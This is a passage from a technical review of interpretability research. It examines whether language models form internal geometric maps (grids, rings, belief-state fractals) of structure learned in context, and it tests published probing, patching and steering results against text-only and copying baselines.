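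Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. A plot of the vectors showed no structure at first, but it showed a clear 4×4 grid after one round of adding neighbours. Single activations from Llama fit this account too. Where *math* followed *plane*, the activation tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

The calculation also shows that a text-only baseline that counts adjacent words in the prompt would find the same square. The word before *a* is *b* half the time and *d* half the time. If each word has its own axis, adding these shares to *a*'s own entry gives exactly $a'$.

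Arditi acknowledges gaps in the explanation. A real head transforms the previous token's vector before adding it, and a large model repeats the process in many layers along with other computation. The simple version also doesn't explain why the grid appears so late, since previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. Longer averages don't explain the delay, because Park and colleagues' window stays at 50 tokens however long the prompt is.

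### Repeated averaging leaves the slowest waves

*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025), published before Arditi's reply, presents a theory that deals with many layers. It assumes that each position divides its attention among earlier occurrences of the same word, occurrences of its neighbours, all words in general, and the first token. These four patterns account for more than 70% of the attention measured in Llama-3.1-8B.

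Under these assumptions, the vectors for a word's occurrences approach a single value as the prompt gets longer, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the position. Each layer then averages that value with those of the neighbouring words. Early activations are still far from their final values, which might explain part of the delay.

Repeated averaging favours patterns that change slowly from one neighbour to the next. Suppose each of 16 words on a ring moves halfway towards the mean of its neighbours in every layer. A wave that completes $k$ cycles around the ring is multiplied each time by

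$$\tfrac12\left(1+\cos\frac{2\pi k}{16}\right).$$

After ten layers, the slowest wave keeps 68% of its size, the next keeps 21%, and a wave with four cycles keeps 0.1%. The slowest waves therefore place the words on a circle, as they do for the months in Karkada and colleagues' work, but here the counts come from one prompt instead of a corpus.

Real activations match this prediction well for simple layouts. The cosine similarity between the model's first two components and the slowest waves is about 0.95 for the grid and 0.93–0.94 for the ring, but only about 0.75 for a hexagonal layout. The theory also explains why the energy falls without reaching zero. The fast waves fade, but the slow ones persist and contribute some energy.

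Yang and colleagues take the attention patterns as given, so they do not explain how the model comes to attend to neighbours. They tested a prediction of the theory by replacing 1% of the steps with jumps to random words. With a long enough prompt, the model's predictions no longer included invalid steps. Counting which words follow each word would produce the same result, because a true neighbour follows a given word at least a quarter of the time, whereas any particular wrong word follows it about 0.06% of the time.

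### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B two layouts at once. In one experiment, the same 16 words had places on both a grid and a ring, and the prompt alternated between stretches of about 100 words from each. They report that at an even mixture, both layouts appear in the activations in "orthogonal subspaces", sets of directions perpendicular to each other. They argue that copying would produce a single blend. They conclude from this and the interventions described below that the model infers structure as well as copying.

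Perpendicular directions are no evidence for this, because principal components are always perpendicular. A small example shows that one blend can contain both layouts. Seven words, numbered from 0 to 6, are arranged on two rings. Neighbours differ by one on the first ring and by two on the second, so the second ring's order is 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5. If half the prompt comes from each ring, previous-token mixing adds to each word a quarter of each of its four neighbours.

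When the words start with perpendicular vectors of equal length, this mixing multiplies a wave with $k$ cycles by

$$1+\tfrac12\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7}+\cos\frac{4\pi k}{7}\right).$$

The factor is 1.20 for $k=1$, 0.44 for $k=2$ and 0.86 for $k=3$. The first two principal components therefore use $k=1$, which puts the words around a circle in the order of the first ring. The third and fourth use $k=3$, which puts them in the order of the second ring, starting with words 0, 2, 4 and 6. So one blended set of vectors shows two complete rings in perpendicular planes.

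A grid and a ring are less symmetrical, so the two layouts might not separate as neatly. Kowalyshyn and colleagues could check this by applying Arditi's mixing step to their own mixture of layouts. They have not yet measured how closely the subspaces match the slow waves of each graph, but they list this as a next step.

Their figures for Dirichlet energy do not support a growing geometry either. Their version divides the energy by the spread of the words around their average, and lower values again mean a more graph-like arrangement. As the prompt grew to 1,400 words, the ring became clearer in the plot, but the energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828, with a reported uncertainty of 0.076. They present this as the geometry changing together with the behaviour, although a more graph-like arrangement would have lowered the energy.

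On this scale, 16 perpendicular vectors with no structure score 1.07, and a perfect circle scores 0.08. Adding the full mean of its neighbours to each perpendicular vector gives 0.40, and adding a quarter of that mean gives 0.84. The reported 0.828 is therefore about what weak mixing would produce. The ring can still be clear in the plot because two components show only a small part of the activations.

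Kowalyshyn and colleagues also compared how much text the model needs to learn each layout. It needed more for the grid than for the ring, which they attribute to a preference for simpler structures, since the grid has 24 links and the ring has 16. But a 100-step walk crosses each link about four times on the grid and six times on the ring, so a copying circuit that needs repetition would also learn the grid more slowly.

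### Patching and steering between the two graphs

To test whether these activations affect predictions, Kowalyshyn and colleagues used patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They paired a grid prompt with a ring prompt ending in the same word, then copied the final activation from the grid run into the ring run. A score of 0 means that the model's predictions still favour the ring's neighbours as much as before, and 1 means that they favour the grid's neighbours as much as in the grid run. The score was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

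Copying activations so close to the output is bound to have a large effect, because they already contain most of the finished prediction. To rule out simple copying of words, the researchers looked separately at grid neighbours that had never been next to the final word in the ring prompt. From layer 26 on, patching favoured these neighbours too.

However, links absent from the ring prompt still appeared in the grid run, which supplied the activation. A walk of 1,400 steps there crosses each of the 24 links about 58 times, so an induction circuit could have copied the neighbours before the patch. The result shows that the final activation carries the prediction, but not how the model made it.

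They then tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations. The vector was the average final activation for grid prompts minus the average for ring prompts. Adding five times this vector to the activations on ring prompts gave a score of 0.449, compared with 0.019 for a random vector of the same length and −0.006 for a vector computed after shuffling the graph labels.

The direction of the steering vector matters, since a random push of the same size does almost nothing. But steering may have removed most of the model's preference for ring neighbours without creating one for grid neighbours. If the original preferences for grid and ring were about equally strong, a model with no preference would score 0.5, so a score near 0.5 does not show that the model now prefers the grid. Steering also had much less effect than patching on the links that were absent from the ring prompt.

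A signal for which graph is active would also be compatible with copying. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, studied sequences in which a token's successor depends on the surrounding pattern. For example, in a text that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, the word after *San* depends on the context. They found that some induction heads in later layers learn to attend to the successor from the right context.

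In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they switched off an attention head in the layer before one of these induction heads. The induction head still attended mostly to successors, but it almost completely lost its ability to select the ones from the right context. A mixed prompt could work the same way, with a signal for grid or ring determining which earlier steps the copying circuit uses, and the circuit would not need a map of either.

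### Does the model use the grid's directions?

Park and colleagues ran a small test of whether their components affect the output. They changed the first two components of the last word's activation to match the average for another word, which moves the activation to that word's place in the plot. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, or 68% when they changed three components, compared with 17% without any change.

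Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, instead deleted the directions from the activations. He made three directions by combining the main components from ten walks with the same words and layout. Deleting them lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while accuracy was 89.7% after deleting three random directions. He concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the copying heads do the task, though not all of it.

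Both results show that the directions matter to the output, but not that the model uses them as a map, because the same directions also distinguish the words from one another. In the four-word square above, all the differences between the mixed vectors lie in one plane. Deleting that plane would make the words' vectors identical, and no circuit could then copy the right successor. Likewise, moving an activation towards another word's average may make it resemble that word's activation, in which case the induction heads would copy that word's successors.

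Ransome's random directions are too weak a control for this. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain on average 0.07% of an activation's squared length, so deleting them was unlikely to have any effect. A better control would be to delete three directions that distinguish the words equally well but do not follow the grid.

He also found that switching off the top 32 "copy heads" lowered accuracy to 28%, and that also deleting the three directions lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from guessing. Ransome says Arditi showed that removing induction heads destroys the geometry, but Arditi found this for previous-token heads. Ransome's accuracy figures for copy heads also match Arditi's results for previous-token heads.

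Another of his results supports neighbour mixing. When each word kept its place, the grid appeared in similar directions across different walks. When he shuffled the same words into new places, the directions barely overlapped. Mixing would have this effect because each direction is a weighted sum of word vectors, and the weights depend on where the words are. If the model had one general set of grid coordinates, it would have used the same directions each time.

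### Questions that copying cannot answer

A model can predict the next step of a walk equally well from a list of the word pairs it has seen or from a map of the grid. To find out which it uses, a researcher needs a question that the list does not answer directly. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked such questions in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation "deployable" in a given context if it plays a causal role in the response, and "inert" if it is present but unused.

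Their first experiment kept next-step prediction but changed where the walk appeared. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, putting the walk either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. All the models predicted well when they only had to continue the walk in their reply, but they struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a new reply before answering. The geometry was equally good in both cases.

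An induction circuit could simply explain this difference. It copies the token that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, so it works when that current token is the last word of the walk. At the start of a new reply, the current token is a formatting marker, which has no useful successor to copy.

In a second experiment, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid. The model had to apply the rule to a new word. A word and its correct answer are never next to each other in the walk, so copying an adjacent word gives the wrong answer. The open models did poorly overall, with a best result of about 40% on the 4×4 grid.

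Even the 40% may overstate their ability. The 4×4 grid has only eight pairs for this rule, and the prompt gave six examples. If the examples are all different, they and the new word take up 13 of the 16 words. A model that guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time.

When Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the smaller grid, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The words' activations were also less grid-like in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues take this to mean that the model was not using the grid in the examples. Neighbour mixing also predicts this difference, because the words before a word in the examples are not its grid neighbours.

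They also tested Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models, which write out their reasoning before answering. These did better on words arranged in a line but failed on grids. The tests cover models from 2025 whose activations were not accessible, so the results cannot show whether an internal grid was present.

### The same geometry with more use

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Park, have since found a way to improve performance. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* used fruit names and a rule of moving two steps to the right, and added up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question. Each demonstration had its own walk, examples and answer. The fruits were in different places each time, so the model could not copy the answer from an earlier demonstration.

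As the number of demonstrations increased, accuracy rose for nine models from seven families. It also rose when the demonstrations used a different kind of layout from the question. But the Dirichlet energy and the accuracy of a probe for neighbouring words did not change much, so the quality of the geometry cannot explain the improvement.

The researchers next tested whether the model used the geometry more when the prompt included demonstrations. They trained a probe to find the directions that distinguish neighbours from other pairs, removed those directions from the activations of the words in the walk, and repeated this 20 times. As a control, they removed random directions, matched to change the activations by the same amount. Removing the probe's directions did more damage than the control, and the gap was larger with demonstrations.

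This is better evidence than Ransome's that the model uses the grid itself, because the answer is not an adjacent word and the control changes the activations by the same amount. It is still incomplete, because the removed directions may also help to identify the fruits, and Matsutani and colleagues say that their control does not account for removing other information the task needs. They also note that part of the gain comes from shortcuts such as eliminating candidates, and they describe the use of the grid as partial.

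Their probe has a weaker baseline, in which they replaced the activations with independent random vectors and got an AUC of about 0.5. Random vectors with neighbours mixed in would have scored higher, because mixing brings neighbours closer together. The probe's success therefore does not show more structure than a previous-token head would supply.

### What follows for claims A, B and C

Claim A fails for the grid that Park and colleagues found. A table of which words are adjacent in the prompt predicts the arrangement, and Arditi's mixing step explains how the model could produce it. By the definition used here, the grid is not private when the text-only description includes word order, though it would look private if the description were a bag of words, which ignores order.

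The comparison with static vectors gives the opposite result, because static vectors cannot predict a random layout. This rules out fixed word associations, as claim B requires, even though the weaker claim A fails. For the weekdays, word associations explain the calendar ring in the leading components but not the new ring in the next two. Kowalyshyn and colleagues' two graphs don't change either conclusion, because adjacent words in the prompt could supply both layouts.

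The evidence differs for the two parts of Claim C. The model computes the arrangement as it reads, since the embeddings at layer 0 contain no grid and switching off previous-token heads disrupts it. Yang and colleagues' theory describes how such a computation could continue over many layers. Whether the model uses the arrangement depends on the task. For predicting the next step, the experiments by Park, Ransome and Kowalyshyn show that the activations matter, but copying could explain their results. In Lepori and colleagues' tasks, the model seems to make little use of the grid. Matsutani and colleagues provide the best evidence of use, which appears mainly after the model has seen other worked examples.

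## Predicting the geometry before looking

Most of the studies so far found an arrangement in a trained model and then looked for an explanation. A stricter design starts with text from a known process. The researcher works out which arrangement an ideal predictor of that text would need, trains a network on the text, and checks whether the activations have that arrangement. Fixing the target in advance leaves less room for choosing a measure that favors the hoped-for result. The researcher also knows exactly what structure the surface of the text supplies.

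### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov process has states that a reader never sees. At each step it emits a token and moves to a state, possibly the one it was already in. For each token $x$, there is a matrix $T^{(x)}$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$.

Even a reader who knows these matrices can only assign a probability to each state. This list of probabilities is the belief vector $b$. When token $x$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief,

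$$b'=\frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of the token, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Take a process with two states and the tokens 0 and 1:

$$T^{(0)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.1\\0.1&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2\\0.2&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The ideal reader starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5). If the text is "0 1", the first token gives (0.35, 0.15), which becomes (0.70, 0.30) after division by 0.5. The second token gives (0.13, 0.29), which becomes (0.31, 0.69) after division by 0.42. If the text is "1 0", the belief becomes (0.30, 0.70) and then (0.60, 0.40). The two texts have the same word counts and the same averaged static vectors, but the ideal reader reaches different beliefs.

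A text-only description that includes position predicts the belief much better. Over the four possible two-token texts, adding up a fixed contribution for each token at each position explains 96% of the variance in the belief. A study that finds beliefs in activations therefore needs a baseline that accounts for each token's position.

Another limitation of this example is that a network would pass the test even if it arranged texts only by their next-token probabilities. The probability that the next token is 0 equals 0.3 plus 0.4 times the first entry of the belief, so texts with similar beliefs also have similar next-token probabilities.

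*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which different beliefs about the current position can give the same next-token prediction. The process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit (0 or 1), and the reader doesn't know where in the cycle the text begins. After "0 1", the next digit must be the random one. After "1 0", it could be either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second.

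### Finding the fractal

The main experiment by Shai and colleagues uses a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. It stays in the same state 90% of the time and emits that state's own token 85% of the time. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it. There are nine copies after two tokens and 27 after three, and the set of reachable beliefs is a fractal.

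They trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations to predict the next token, without giving it any information about the states. They then fitted a linear regression from the final activation $h$ to the correct belief, $b\approx Wh+c$, and the fitted points reproduced the fractal in detail.

A regression with 64 inputs might produce many shapes, so several controls tested for this. When fitted on 20% of the data, the regression still worked on the other 80%. When the beliefs were shuffled among the texts, every fitted point fell at the centre of the triangle. The fractal was also missing early in training. The shape therefore depends on which text produced which activation and on what the network has learned. None of these controls measures how much of the shape a simple model could recover from tokens and positions alone.

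Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, come close to answering that. In a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3, they found that the attention weights hardly depend on the tokens and fade with distance. The attention step therefore adds a separate correction for each token. If $\pi$ is the starting belief, $\pi_x$ the belief after seeing only token $x$, and $T$ the sum of the token matrices, the result after $d$ tokens is

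$$\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\left(\pi_{x_s}T^{\,d-s}-\pi\right).$$

For "0 1" in the two-state example, the final 1 lowers the first state's probability by 0.20 and the earlier 0 raises it by 0.08. Adding both changes to the initial 0.50 gives 0.38, but the correct belief is 0.31 because Bayes' rule combines the tokens non-additively.

The activations just after attention formed a different fractal, which matched this additive formula. After the feed-forward step, they matched the true beliefs. A linear function of the text could supply roughly the additive part, so the feed-forward step supplies the rest. Piotrowski and colleagues also found both shapes using principal components, sometimes after a slight rotation, without fitting to the beliefs, so the fractal is the main arrangement of the activations and not an obscure direction that a probe happened to find.

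### Beliefs beyond the next token

Mess3 has the same limitation as the two-state example, since its beliefs and next-token predictions are similarly arranged. Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second transformer on a process that emits two random digits followed by a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they match. No single digit helps predict any other. The process has 36 possible beliefs, and many of them lead to the same prediction for the next digit.

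The regression failed on each layer alone, including the final one, but succeeded on the joined activations from all the layers. Comparing distances between the fitted points with the true distances gave an R² of 0.95 for distances between beliefs and 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

The 0.31 adds little evidence, because the regression's target was the beliefs and any good fit would have given roughly this value. It mostly reflects how the process relates beliefs to predictions. The stronger evidence is that the regression fit well at all. Testing the fit on unseen texts matters more here than it did for Mess3, because the regression has 256 inputs (four layers of 64 numbers) and there are at most 2,046 texts of up to ten binary digits. Fitting within groups of beliefs that share a next-token prediction would be a more direct test.

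A network has a reason to keep such distinctions, because two texts with the same next token may need different predictions later, and later positions can draw on what the network has already computed. But a transformer can also attend to the original tokens, so this argument is weaker for transformers than for recurrent networks, which carry forward a single running state. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts this process perfectly without a linear belief geometry. Good prediction therefore does not require that geometry, and whether training produces it is an empirical question.

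### Rival geometries and several processes at once

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) compared the predicted arrangement with a rival one, using Mess3 and two processes that no finite set of hidden states can generate. For one of these two, the beliefs fill a disc instead of a triangle, and physicists would describe them as states of a single quantum bit. The networks are ordinary software, and "quantum" refers only to the shortest description of the process.

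The alternative to the true process was a model that uses only the last three tokens, so it describes only the surface of the text. Riechers and colleagues fitted the activations to each set of beliefs and compared the angles between pairs of texts. In both transformers and recurrent networks, the R² was 0.99–1.00 for the true process, compared with 0.36–0.88 for the three-token model. Untrained networks fitted the true process's beliefs poorly.

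This rules out simple storage of recent tokens, but that is a weak baseline. For texts of three or more tokens, that baseline represents any two different endings as completely unrelated, so it cannot express partial similarity. A baseline that sums fading contributions from each token would be a harder test.

Real text depends on many hidden variables at once. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Transformers learn factored representations* by running five processes in parallel and combining their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Tracking each process requires a belief with three entries. A joint belief over all combinations has 3⁵ = 243 entries and varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs vary in only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

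Covering 95% of the variance in the network's activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. At the same threshold, the theory predicts 10 dimensions for separate beliefs and 135 for a joint one, so the network had learned to keep the beliefs separate. When randomly replacing some tokens made separate beliefs inaccurate, the network still learned them first and used more dimensions only later in training.

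Part of this arrangement was present at layer 0. The trained token embeddings had about 12 important dimensions, which sorted the tokens by the hidden symbol each process had contributed. Static vectors could share this part of the arrangement. The experiment also doesn't test whether the model represents anything beyond the next token, because each process's belief corresponds exactly to its own next-symbol prediction.

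### A graph stored in the weights

A network works out beliefs while reading. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) instead studies what a network stores during training. Its main example is a path-star graph, in which many arms of equal length run outwards from a root. Each node is an arbitrary token, so its position in the graph can't be inferred from its name.

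The training data include each edge in both directions, written as a node followed by its neighbour. In a second task, the model receives the leaf at the end of an arm and must output the path from the root to that leaf. The first step is the difficult one, because the model must choose the right arm immediately. A random choice among $d$ arms is right with probability $1/d$.

A lookup table stores each edge as a separate entry, and the node vectors can be random. To find the right arm, the model would have to follow the links back from the leaf one by one before producing any output. Learning to do this with feedback on only the final answer should get exponentially harder as the arms get longer.

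Transformers learned the task anyway. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained them on all of a graph's edges and on the first step for 75% of its paths. On the remaining paths, the models chose the right first step with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes. Similar models fail on far smaller graphs when the prompt supplies the edges, much as models have trouble using word grids.

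The arrangement of the node vectors may explain how the models succeed. A leaf's vector is closer to the first node on its own arm than to the first nodes on other arms. This was still true when the models trained only on edges, where a leaf and that first node never appear in the same example. The models did need some training on paths to reach high accuracy.

### Why not a lookup table?

Noroozizadeh and colleagues reject four explanations for this preference.

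- Training on paths cannot be the cause, since edges alone produce the geometry.
- The models have room for a lookup table. On small graphs, they learned one when the researchers froze the node vectors, and the geometry also appeared without the usual penalties on large weights.
- A lookup table is not harder to find. In wide models on a small graph it took two training steps, while the geometry took about 100.
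- The geometry is not a shorter description. A path-star graph has one edge fewer than it has nodes, so listing the edges takes about as much space as giving every node a position. By their calculation, the lookup table is at most twice as complex.

They then turn to a simpler network, similar to Node2Vec, that has one vector per node and predicts edges from dot products. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix and $D$ the diagonal matrix of each node's number of neighbours. The learned vectors line up with the leading eigenvectors of $A-D$, except the one that has the same value at every node. These eigenvectors vary slowly along the edges, like the slow waves that Karkada and colleagues derived from word counts.

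A graph with three arms of three nodes shows why this helps. The two leading eigenvectors put the root at the centre and the arms at 120 degrees to one another. If the leaves are at distance 1 from the root, the first nodes are at 0.45 and the second nodes at 0.80. A leaf has a cosine similarity of 1 with the first node on its own arm and −0.5 with the first nodes on the other arms. The model can therefore find the correct arm with one comparison instead of a chain of lookups.

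Earlier theories attributed this preference for slow patterns to a shortage of dimensions or a penalty on weights. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed it without either, but have only a partial proof of why it arises. They conjecture that transformers, whose geometry is less tidy, combine the same effect with a lookup table. Some models also place neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. A distance matrix for such a model would seem to show no map, even though a probe could recover one.

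The spectral account explains the arrangement after the fact, so it is a weaker test than the belief experiments. The node names do not predict the geometry, which supports claim A. But the simple network, a static-vector method trained on the same edges, produces a cleaner map than the transformer does. Relative to that baseline, geometric memory is not private, and claim B fails.

### Numbers drawn from a distribution

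Both of these designs train a new network. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) also controls the process but uses Llama-3.2-1B, a model already trained on ordinary text. The prompts are lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as "533,460,689". After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely match the distribution. The researchers read the activation at the comma, so the token is always the same.

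When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of 100, the activations followed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with a mean of 500 gave a second curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. The researchers call these curves belief manifolds. They knew the mean and the spread in advance but did not derive the shape of the curves, so the experiment meets only half of the strong design.

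A probe that classified activations by which of nine means they came from was right 87% of the time at the layer labeled 0 and 99% at layer 15. Layer 0 must come after the first attention step, since a probe on the comma's embedding would do no better than chance. One attention step thus supplies most of the information about the mean, perhaps by averaging the vectors of the earlier numbers.

Such an average could produce both curves. Suppose the static vectors for 0 to 999 lie along a semicircle, much as the vectors for historical years lie on an open curve. A higher mean moves the average further along the arc, and a larger spread pulls it towards the centre, perpendicular to the arc. Sarfati and colleagues do not report this baseline, which could be computed by averaging the model's own number embeddings for each prompt.

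The same objection applies to their steering result. They moved activations in a straight line from the point for mean 300 towards the point for mean 700. Halfway along, the model's predictions had the intended mean of 500 but much too large a spread. When they followed the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100. If the activations were averages of number vectors, the halfway point would be the average for a list that takes half its numbers from each distribution. Such a list has a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224, so a wider prediction would not be surprising.

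In another test, the list switched from mean 300 to mean 700 after 1,000 numbers. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to settle. An equal average of all the numbers so far can't explain this, because its mean would have reached only 336 after 100 new numbers. An average that favours recent numbers fits better. When the new numbers have 95% of the weight, its mean is already 680 but its standard deviation is still 133. The model therefore doesn't have to track the mean and spread separately for the spread to settle later.

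### Text without a known process

Ordinary text has no published matrices. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state without them, as any summary of the text so far that predicts the future as well as the full text does. Belief states in this sense exist for any text, but the text itself also meets the definition, so a researcher can't use the definition to determine which geometry to look for.

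The original theory has further problems at this scale. Shai and colleagues note that exact beliefs would be impossible to calculate and would need more dimensions than a model has, so models would have to compress them. They also note that the theory describes ideal predictors, which language models are not. A model could save dimensions by keeping separate beliefs for separate variables, but the evidence that networks do this comes from small ones.

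Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, compromised by hiding a known variable in fairly natural text. While Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea steered it at each token along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction lasted about 20 tokens on average, then changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Because the steered model's word probabilities are available, Bayes' rule gives the exact belief about which direction is active at every token.

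Jerpelea trained a new model with 110 million parameters on these documents. A linear probe recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and correctly identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal reader. A second model was trained on text with the same eight directions but no ring, so any direction could follow any other. A linear probe on this model had an R² of 0.41.

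Most of the score therefore comes from recognising how each direction affects the wording, and only 0.08 comes from knowing the ring. The 0.08 gain disappeared in the opening stretch of each document, before any change of direction, where knowing the ring cannot help. The second model is a good control because its text differs only in the order of the same elements. Word counts from the last 20 or so tokens would be worth adding because they might recover much of the 0.41.

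Jerpelea also tested whether the eight directions themselves lie on a ring. Their average activations formed a ring in the right order, but this first result was misleading because each average included tokens written just after a change, when the activations still carried traces of a neighbouring direction. Such mixing alone produces a ring, as it does for the word grids.

Using only the opening stretches removed the traces, and the ring disappeared from the plot. A search for a circular pattern in the known order still found one, which explained 38% of the variance between the averages. The effect is modest, since the mean share over all 2,520 possible orders must be 2/7, or 29%. But the true order ranked first, compared with near the middle in the model trained without the ring. This is the best evidence so far that the order of hidden events can shape a geometry in realistic text, though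 it comes from one small model and Jerpelea did not test whether the model uses the ring.

Other researchers use a model's own answers in place of the missing process. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was after each sentence. Linear probes predicted these ratings from activations recorded without the question, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Distances between six emotions in the ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with those in the activations and 0.93 with those in human judgments of emotion words.

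The controls make these numbers less striking. For a set of arbitrary concepts, the probes' error was only slightly larger, at 0.11, and the correlation between ratings and activations was still 0.71. Six concepts have only 720 possible orders, so a Mantel test could not give a p-value below 0.0014, although Bigelow and colleagues report values below 0.001. The study also lacks a text-only baseline, which matters because Barenholtz found that static vectors distinguish emotions in stories quite well. The ratings show that the activations agree with the model's answers, but not that either reflects more than the wording.

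Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a large model, Gemma-2-9B, for belief geometry without knowing the variable. The search looked for groups of features whose combined activity fills a triangle or a tetrahedron. Features that each respond to a different context can fill such a shape too, so Levinson also required a text's position in the shape to predict the next token better than the best single feature did.

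Of 13 candidates, five passed this test on at least one set of texts, and none of the three random groups did. The test favours the position because it has at least two free coordinates and a single feature has only one, but the random groups had the same advantage and still failed. The test also uses only the next token, so it cannot distinguish beliefs that differ only in what they imply for later text.

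Only one candidate also responded to steering better than all the random groups, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary. That candidate seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, which is easy to tell from the pronouns. Most of the other candidates also concern properties visible in the text, such as formality and grammatical role, so word counts would be a natural next baseline.

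## Testing whether the model uses the arrangement

Claim C is that the model computes the arrangement while reading and uses it to produce its output. Decoding can support only the first part. To test the second, a researcher changes the activations during a run and checks whether the output changes as expected from the arrangement.

### Three ways to change an activation

Removal deletes a chosen set of directions from the activations, using the projection that Acevedo and colleagues applied to grammar, and the model finishes its run with what is left. If the output gets worse, the cause may be the loss of the arrangement or just the loss of a large part of the activation. Removing random directions doesn't distinguish between these causes, because random directions hold almost none of the activation, as in Ransome's experiment. A matched-spectrum control is fairer because it removes other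 directions with the same spectrum, meaning that the activations vary along them by the same amounts.

Patching copies an activation from one run into another, as Kowalyshyn and colleagues did with their grid and ring prompts. Patching is most informative when the two prompts differ only in the structure under test, because otherwise the patch may carry over information about their words.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes such a pair of prompts. The correct prompt gives ten English words with their Spanish translations, such as *dog* with *perro* and *cat* with *gato*. The shuffled prompt contains the same words but pairs them wrongly, such as *dog* with *gato*. If part of the activation from the correct prompt makes the model translate correctly after the shuffled prompt, the choice of words cannot explain the improvement.

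Steering adds a vector $v$ to the activation $h$, giving $h'=h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. As in the experiment with the grid and the ring, $v$ is often the difference between two averages. The usual controls are a random vector of equal length and a vector recomputed after shuffling the labels, which removes the contrast but keeps the prompts and the procedure the same.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used both, and added a third control that matched how much each vector disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. Over 109 settings, the real vectors shifted behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all three controls produced shifts near zero. The study notes that this doesn't mean the vector is the model's only representation of the behaviour.

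Random vectors can also change a model's output. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), 20 to 36 of the 50 random directions tested at each layer visibly changed the text, though none brought out the model's assistant persona, which was the effect under study. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), random vectors pushed some models from Chinese towards English. A researcher should therefore measure the specific change the arrangement predicts and check how much of that change random vectors also produce.

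Steering along a curve replaces the single vector with a series of steps. If $m(\theta)$ is the average activation for prompts with the value $\theta$, the researcher adds $m(\theta')-m(\theta)$ to move from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. Sarfati and colleagues found that the path matters, because following a straight line between two means gave predictions with too wide a spread. Shuffling the values among the prompts before computing the averages would be a suitable control, because it keeps the activations but destroys their order.

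### Use and origin are separate questions

An intervention shows whether the model uses a direction, but not where the information along it came from, because a direction that only encodes a word in the prompt can also steer the output. A text-only baseline helps identify the source of the information, but it cannot show whether the model uses it. Together, the two tests have four possible outcomes.

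| | Intervention has the predicted effect | Intervention does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Text-only baseline predicts the arrangement** | The model uses structure that the text or word associations could supply | The structure is available without the model, and there is no evidence of use |
| **Text-only baseline fails** | The arrangement is private and in use, the best case for claim C | The arrangement is private but may be a by-product |

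Language steering belongs in the top left cell. It changes the language of the model's output, but the characters alone are enough to tell Chinese from English. Likewise, successful steering with an emotion or pain direction would not change the finding that static vectors separate much of the same material.

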